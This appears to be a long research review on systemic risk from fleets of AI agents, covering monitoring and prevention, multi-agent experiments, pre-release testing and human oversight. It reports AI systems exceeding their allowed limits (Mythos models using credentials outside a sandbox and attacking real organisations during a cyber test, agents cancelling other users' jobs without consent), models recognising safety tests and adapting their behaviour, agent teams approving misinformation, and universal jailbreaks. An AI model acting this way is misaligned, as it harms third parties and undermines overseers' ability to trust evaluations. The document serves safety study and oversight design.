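Nagaraj and Lee claim that no amount of monitoring lowers the risk of irreversible harm. In their model, irreversible actions, such as payments that nobody can recall, happen instantly and at a fixed average rate. If a fleet takes one such action every ten years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Adding monitors or making them faster doesn't change this figure, because they can detect the action only once it is complete. Prevention, such as removing the agents' permission to make large payments, does lower it.

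This result depends on the assumption that review can't stop an action before it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and say that monitoring can help if the action takes time to become final. They count a settlement delay or a confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what an agent can do by itself. Holding a payment until a person approves it is therefore prevention, while reading about the payment in a log the next day is monitoring. So the result is an argument against letting irreversible actions go ahead and reviewing them later, not against human approval.

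An approval step that catches most harmful actions can still fall far short when each one it misses is very costly. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a single agent, irreversible transfers cause an average loss of about $148,000 in the worst 1% of sessions, under the most damaging attack they include. The firm's limit for this average is $2,500. Reviewers who held every transfer for review would have to stop about 98% of the harmful ones to meet it. If they stopped 90%, the average loss would still be nearly $15,000. These amounts are illustrative.

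The model also leaves out warning signs. An agent about to send customer data to an attacker might first spend several minutes opening unusual files. A monitor that noticed this could suspend the agent's access before it sent anything. Nagaraj and Lee exclude this possibility by assuming that intervention can't change the rate of irreversible actions. Their conclusion is convincing for instant actions that come without warning, but not for all irreversible harm.

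Firms may also spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee show that when a compromise can spread between firms, the shortfall is largest for the firms whose agents could spread it furthest. This gives regulators a reason to set minimum standards for those firms.

### Harm without a faulty agent

Groups of agents can also cause harm when each agent does what its designers intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a taxonomy of such risks, developed from existing research and two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents follow one another and cause sharp price swings, or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement.

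In the welfare scenario, one agency's agent wrongly labels a claimant as high-risk. Other agencies' agents treat the label as evidence, so the early mistake looks like agreement among many systems. The agencies then investigate people with that label more often, find more infractions and take this as confirmation that the label is right. Some claimants, sensibly for each of them, apply for less help to avoid attention, but the agencies interpret fewer applications as less need and cut their budgets. Eventually, people or the agents that represent them may stop using the system. An audit of one agency's agent might find the original mistake, but it would miss most of the harm that followed.

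Darius and colleagues base this scenario partly on real cases, including SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. These cases show that automated decisions can do serious harm, but they didn't involve networks of AI agents. The scenario therefore shows how such a network could cause harm, but not how likely that is.

Another taxonomy, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues at the Cooperative AI Foundation, starts from the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against people's interests. A remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, better communication between agents may prevent coordination failures but make collusion easier. Darius and colleagues add new risks, such as harm when agents leave a system that others rely on.

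### Abilities that no single agent has

Some researchers think groups of agents could also develop new abilities. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

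The argument is partly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for many tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialized models and need ways to combine them. Shared communication standards already make this easier. A better coordinating agent could suddenly increase what the whole network can do. Nobody might notice at first, because developers usually test models one at a time. A network could in principle pass a capability threshold that none of its members had reached.

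The financial report supports this idea only modestly, because it shows a designed division of labour, and one agent with all four sets of tools might do the same job. Tomašev and colleagues also relied on the limits of single agents, noting that most models could then handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By late 2026, a single agent could often complete work that takes a skilled programmer a day. General ability may therefore appear in one system first, although stronger agents would also make stronger groups.

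Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- Market design: agents trade services inside a controlled environment, under identities tied to their legal owners. They pay fees for burdens they place on others, and may have to deposit money that they lose if they cause harm. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal.
- Safety of each agent: every agent must meet minimum standards before it enters, including resistance to attacks and a reliable way to shut it down.
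- Monitoring: overseers look for sudden jumps in what groups can do and for stable clusters of agents that may be forming a more capable whole. They keep some warning levels secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.
- Regulation: laws assign liability for a group's actions, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and authorities stop any one group from gathering too much computing power.

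With this approach, overseers can see messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a single model. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses. The controlled environment is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm there. People are meant to check important outputs, but agents could produce far more than people can review, or manipulate the reviewers. The central bodies that run the identity system and monitoring would be attractive targets, and anyone who took control of them could turn off the safeguards. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to careless ones. Many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

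The four layers also add little protection if they all miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues rely on AI in several layers, including to judge whether an agent has fulfilled a contract and to monitor the market. If those systems ran on the same model as the agents, a single blind spot could weaken several layers at once.

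## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The formulas for contagion and following need numbers that nobody has measured in a real fleet. Researchers have started with smaller experiments, which run groups of agents in simulated offices, clinics and markets and compare them with a single agent or with people. Most of the groups did worse on some measure, though the gap varied greatly with the model and the task. In one test of herding, agents did better than finance professionals.

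### When a team behaves worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on the same 12 jobs, mainly using Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the jobs, the agents wrote a consultant's proposal for a client that could reach its goal by harmful means. Shen and colleagues based these ten jobs on US enforcement cases, including one about discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew the most views. The other used a limited budget to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

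The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the job more often, since each refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1 without knowing their origin, and gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38.

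The transcripts suggest two explanations. First, a manager agent splits the job into narrow parts, so the agent that works out the financial projections doesn't consider whether the plan is ethical. Second, agents that do object have little influence. In the consultancies, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method still approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

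Teams don't always have this problem. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, but they were a poor test because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's principles when working alone but departs from them in a team.

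### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using five Claude models. In the software teams they studied, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, each responsible for one module.

The sepsis task had two official goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so agents had to catch at least 27 to reach 95%. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases meant an average cost of at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

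Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

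Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, an effect psychologists know from studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people present could help. In some runs, no agent ran the finished program on real data, so none saw the missed patients. In others, an agent saw them but did nothing because the fault was in another agent's module. This inaction is partly a side effect of good training. Developers want agents to keep to their assigned task, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do harm.

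To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence but not proof, because runs in which an agent tried a fix may have differed in other ways. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for its labels. For the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

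In the sepsis task, having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

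In the most reliable remedy, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. The lead restored the testing and repair that a single agent would have done. The document barely affected testing, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious within its own module. On the recommender, the two together brought teams within a few points of a single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers would have to check whether the remedy works for theirs.

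### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Somebody must have the power to appoint a safety lead, and there may be no such person when each agent works for a different user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. They compared a coordinator, which is a single agent that served all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

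| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers' queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Full appointment calendar at a clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

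In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output alone would reward it.

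When teams at the clinic missed an urgent patient, they often had the information they needed. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had made the booking. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it could see the message when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs.

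Each problem had its own fix. The Opus 5 clinic teams rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when given clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, but 46% succeeded when rerun without any change, so chance explains much of the apparent recovery.

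Using one coordinator for everyone avoids conflicts between agents, but it exposes everyone to the same failure. Competing firms would also have to trust the coordinator with their plans. A designer would have to weigh these dangers against the disadvantage of separate agents shown in the experiments.

### When similar agents make the same choice

Agents can also interfere with each other because they make similar choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started a software project, and 18 of them chose the same name for their own line of work. The duplicate names were harmless, but similar behaviour was harmful in a shared job queue, where the agents all kept repeating their requests to get their jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

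*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a traffic experiment in which groups of 50 GPT agents chose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction, but they didn't all settle on one road.

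People in mixed groups increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' travel time averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. This kept the group's total travel time below that of a group made up only of agents, but the users whose agents drove for them bore most of the delay. The agents had received the same message and reasoned about it in much the same way, without any model malfunctioning.

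One easy remedy is to give the agents different inputs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Gemini groups completed 5.0 on average without extra information, 5.5 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The remedy does not work for every model, since Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition.

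### How errors spread through a team

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, propose a measure of how far a problem spreads. They run a team twice on the same request, once normally and once with one or more agents, or the information they share, tampered with. They then score how much each agent's output differs between the two runs, taking account of changed numbers, names, wording and decisions. The measure is:

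harm amplification = change across all agents ÷ change in the agents targeted

If the targeted agent's output changes by 0.2 and the other agents' outputs change by 0.6 in total, the amplification is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A value of 1 means that only the targeted agent's output changed.

Rahman and colleagues tested a simulated finance firm of seven specialist agents running on gpt-4o-mini, now an old model. Without defences, amplification averaged 3.9 when a single agent was compromised, but only about 1.5 to 1.6 when several agents colluded, when their shared information was corrupted, or when the tampering was delayed or persisted in memory. Targeting several agents lowers the ratio because its denominator starts out larger and fewer untouched agents are left to affect. These attacks still did more damage than compromising a single agent, which had the lowest score on a separate damage measure,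 at 0.18. Delayed or persistent tampering had the highest, at 0.49.

The ratio can also improve while the total stays the same. In one scenario, a safeguard that checks each agent's output against the evidence it used cut the amplification ratio from 3.4 to 1.5, but only because the targeted agent's own output changed more. The total change across the team remained 0.55. The safeguard was still useful, since the attack succeeded in 6% of attempts instead of 44%. Its main drawback was false alarms, which stopped about a third of legitimate requests across the tests with one compromised agent. A firm that reports the ratio should therefore also report the total change, the damage and the false alarms.

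In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied team structure. They built teams of agents with six popular software frameworks, planted one plausible but outdated claim in the first agent's instructions, and counted how many agents came to rely on it. With five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in some teams that had a reviewer.

Their model resembles the contagion formula but follows individual links. Let β be the chance that a message from one misled agent misleads its reader. An agent that reads messages from k misled agents is then misled with probability:

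1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams where every agent read every other agent's messages, the best estimate of β was 0.37, meaning that one misled agent had a 37% chance of misleading another, and three together had a 75% chance. In chains, where each agent passed work to the next, β was 0.92. The final share of misled agents was still similar, at 98% in the open teams and 92% in the chains, because each agent in the open teams read messages from more agents.

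Agents can also recover by noticing the error and dropping it. If every agent reads d others and recovers with probability δ in each round, the number of agents holding the error initially rises when β × d is greater than δ. The estimates of δ were 2.5% or less. At that rate, the number would rise even in a ring where each agent reads only one other, so removing links would slow the spread without stopping it. Better checking is more promising because it lowers β and raises δ.

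One structure, the star, limited the spread of errors that began with a worker. Workers in a star communicate only through a supervisor, which usually didn't pass the error on, so it reached 10% to 16% of the agents. Errors that began with the supervisor reached all of them. A firm that uses a star should therefore put its strongest checks on the supervisor. Early correction also helped, since nearly four times as many rounds of contaminated work came before a correction at the sixth step as before one at the second.

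Xie and colleagues also built a filter that compares the claims in each message with ones already confirmed, and can look up outside evidence for the rest. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The 100% figure needs qualification because the claim was in an agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result in most of the frameworks, but claims presented with false authority or urgency usually did. How far an error spreads depends on how credible it looks and which agents read it.

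### A herding experiment in which agents did better

The strongest contrary evidence concerns herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

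Traders take turns buying or selling an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. In the simplest version, the price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, because the purchase suggests a good signal. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 to this trader, who should sell at 70. A trader who buys anyway because the first one did is herding.

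Across two versions of the experiment, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models bought or sold regardless of their signals, or did not trade, in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models traded against their own signals, they tended to go against the crowd. If agents in real markets behaved like this, the social multiplier would be smaller for them than for human traders.

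In some versions of the game, following others is the profitable choice, but the models often failed to do so. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable, the models began to follow others, though still reluctantly. A bank that tuned its agents for profit might therefore get more herding than the basic experiment suggests. The models were also sensitive to labels, and made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad.

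Hansen and Lee say that they did not try to model a realistic market, and they do not address the danger of many traders sharing a model. Agents that never copy one another can still sell together if the same news leads them to the same conclusion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated markets, agents' stabilising effect on prices disappeared when they shared the same information, and prices could become less stable than with uninformed traders alone. Low herding is therefore reassuring about contagion through imitation, but it is weak evidence about the risk from common exposure.

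### What small, simulated groups cannot show

A group of agents can fail for reasons other than their interaction. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing for this by removing the connection between the agents and keeping everything else the same. If the failure remains, the interaction wasn't needed to produce it. Comparing one agent with a team is a less controlled test, because the team also differs in its instructions and in how it divides the work.

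Paliskara and colleagues came closer to the recommended test by running some teams without messages. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget fell from 30% to 7% of the best possible result. But the Opus 5 clinic teams, which could still read shared patient notes, improved from 70% to 81%. There is no general answer to whether communication makes a group of agents safer.

The experiments also don't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. The researchers chose tasks with a built-in conflict, such as a budget too small for everyone or a safety goal that costs money. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a 59-point gap on one such task doesn't measure how much worse agent teams are at hospitals in general. Simulations also leave out the people who might notice a problem and switch an agent off, and the customers and suppliers through whom real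 damage could grow. The results could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

The largest limitation of these experiments is the small size of the groups. Most of the teams had fewer than 20 agents, the clinic teams had up to 52, and Anthropic ran groups of up to 80. Cost is one reason, since a single pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with one Opus 5 team in each, uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Trends in small groups also can't simply be extended to thousands of agents. For example, participation fell between teams of four and teams of sixteen, but the two sizes were tested on different scenarios, so the fall may not be due to size alone.

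An economy-wide fleet would also involve many owners, several developers and connections that no researcher controls. None of these experiments allowed an error to spread between real companies through their payments, contracts and software, so they can't provide the rate of spread in the contagion formula.

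## Tests of models before release

At release, most of what a developer knows about a model comes from testing it in isolation. Later stages of the risk-management cycle depend on these tests, so a misleading result can affect the release decision, the choice of safeguards and how much freedom deployers give their agents.

### Four kinds of test

A capability test measures the most a model can do. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task would get a misleadingly low score.

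A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model may be able to delete a company's backups but almost never do so. Testers might give an agent a job it could finish faster by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule.

In a safeguard stress test, people try to get past a model's refusals and filters to see how much effort it takes. According to the UK government, testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system they tested remained vulnerable in some way.

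A trial in a realistic environment gives the model working tools and a long task, and sometimes a live internet connection. In one AISI trial, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

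The trial revealed behaviour that a closed test might have missed, but people outside the trial bore the consequences. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### From a score to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives enough detail to trace how test scores informed a decision. Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

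Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 targets. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success and plans to drop it.

Anthropic concluded from these results that the model may cross CB-1. Without waiting to be certain, it applied the matching safeguards, including real-time filters, restricted access and protection against theft of the model's weights. This was sensible, because an unnecessary filter does far less harm than a missing one. But the scores probably had little effect on the decision, since Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities.

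The decision on CB-2 relied more on judgement. In an RNA sequence-design task, the model roughly matched the best of 57 human participants. In a 16-hour exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists.

Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Experts had found that it rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The biology experts' median rating of how much the model helped was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with strict filters, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

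Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises this way of deciding. He agrees that the next version falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that the method would reveal a dangerous jump in ability before it happened.

His stronger disagreement is about AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because this estimate was uncertain and close to 2, reasonable people could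 disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

### When a model suspects a test

In November 2026, Anthropic published the results of a propensity test in a sandbox that researchers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Despite this large apparent improvement, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's own tests.

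Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. If awareness prevents all misbehaviour in a share *a* of the scenarios, the overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% comes entirely from the remaining scenarios, where the rate is 3.1% ÷ (1 − *a*).

| Share of scenarios in which awareness prevents misbehaviour | Rate of misbehaviour in the rest |
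|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. The 43% comes from a measure closer to behaviour. It is the share of audit transcripts in which Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. None of these percentages comes from the sandbox test, so the table can't correct the 3.1%, but it shows how much that result depends on an effect that nobody has measured.

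Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that mistakes a real company for a simulated one can do real damage. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence.

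The fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to improved training or to newer models recognising the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these made newer models behave better. The results for Opus 5.5 give some support to the training explanation, because its rate in the sandbox test was almost the same, at 3.3%, although it showed less evaluation awareness than Mythos 5.2.

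Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its guidance, Anthropic tells Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The company also draws on other evidence, including monitoring of its staff's use of the models, and rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

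These are reasonable precautions, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. A developer could make a rough estimate by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic files and tool responses. A large difference would suggest that awareness mattered. Monitoring models in use can't fully replace such tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

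### How many clean tests are enough?

Even if a model behaves exactly as it would at work, a test can easily miss a rare failure. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails in 0.3% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is about 5%. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. If agents built on the model carry out a million tasks a day, that limit allows about 3,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero.

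If a model completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. To bring that limit down to one failure a day for a model that does a million tasks a day, a tester would need about three million failure-free trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and every run of a scenario turns out the same way. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. The calculation gives even less assurance against attackers, who can keep searching for an input that works.

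Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for rare failures. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of including one. Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage of this search flagged, and found no other cases that were as serious.

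All four cases came from tests built by one partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Failures that cluster in this way are hard to find by random sampling. Testers may find more of them by looking for unusual conditions, such as wrong instructions, broken permission checks or a tool that returns stale data. Having Claude review its own transcripts makes a large search practical, though the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

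### From one model to a fleet

Systemic risk also depends on how failures are spread over time. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 could mean about 3,000 scattered failures every day. It could also mean that all million tasks fail on three days in every thousand, if an outside event triggers a shared fault. A thousand trials run in one week may not include such an event.

Tests of one model also leave out interactions between agents, which made a large difference for some models in the sepsis experiment. A developer can test teams of its own agents, but the number of combinations grows quickly when other companies' agents are included. If ten companies each have three versions of an agent in use, there are 405 pairs and 3,240 groups of three in which each agent comes from a different company. Each pair could also behave differently with other tools or instructions.

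Commercial interests make it harder for companies to test their agents together. A bank and a software supplier that wanted to do so might have to reveal their agents' instructions, spending limits and records of failures. Rival developers might have to give each other access to unreleased models. If something went wrong, each company would have a reason to blame the other's agent, and both might prefer not to publish the result.

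A neutral laboratory could reduce the problem by letting each company supply an agent that the others can interact with but not inspect. AISI would be a plausible host because it already tests leading systems from several developers. It would still need deployers' help to reproduce the tools and permissions that agents have in real firms. Even then, it could test only a few combinations of agents, so it would do best to start with the most widely used agents and those that can move money or change shared records.

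### Testing again, and testing by outsiders

A pre-release test applies to one version of a model at one time. METR (2026) based its pre-release observations of Mythos 5.2 on an early version and dated them September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It had access to the model through an API (the interface that software uses to reach the model) and received some information from Anthropic.

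The UK government has AISI test leading systems before and after deployment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, when a company's own agents may already be working on its code. Checks that apply only to public launches would miss these risks, so some tests may need to happen earlier.

Outside testers can check a developer's assumptions and compare models from different companies, but their tests have the same statistical limits as the developer's own, and models can recognise these tests too. AISI's 96% figure came from an outside test.

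Repeated testing also needs more data than most deployers have. Suppose an update doubles an agent's failure rate from 1% to 2%. In a test of 500 tasks, a firm would expect about 10 failures instead of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, it would need to run about 2,300 tasks on each version. A developer or public body could run these tests once for thousands of deployers. It would have to keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly, because a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer.

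## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

Tests before release miss rare failures, so developers and deployers rely partly on people to catch harmful actions while agents are in use. Researchers have long studied how well people supervise machines, and recent experiments have extended that work to AI agents.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

The autonomy ladder described earlier includes three kinds of supervision: approval before an action, monitoring with the power to step in, and review afterwards. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the common terms "human in the loop" for active involvement in decisions and "human on the loop" for watching and stepping in when needed. They recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low risks.

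Reviewing an action afterwards may be enough if it can still be undone, such as an order that the supplier will cancel, but a sent email can't be recalled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore considers later review insufficient where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who combined several methods of supervision. They set limits for their coding agents in advance, planned work with them, watched them work and reviewed the results.

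### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the right information, enough time and knowledge to notice and interpret warning signs, the authority to act, and a means of intervening that works in the situation. For example, a buyer who spots a strange order but can't pause the agent is responsible for something they can't control. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present isn't enough. Their conditions come from earlier research and expert discussion, and nobody has shown that meeting all of them guarantees success.

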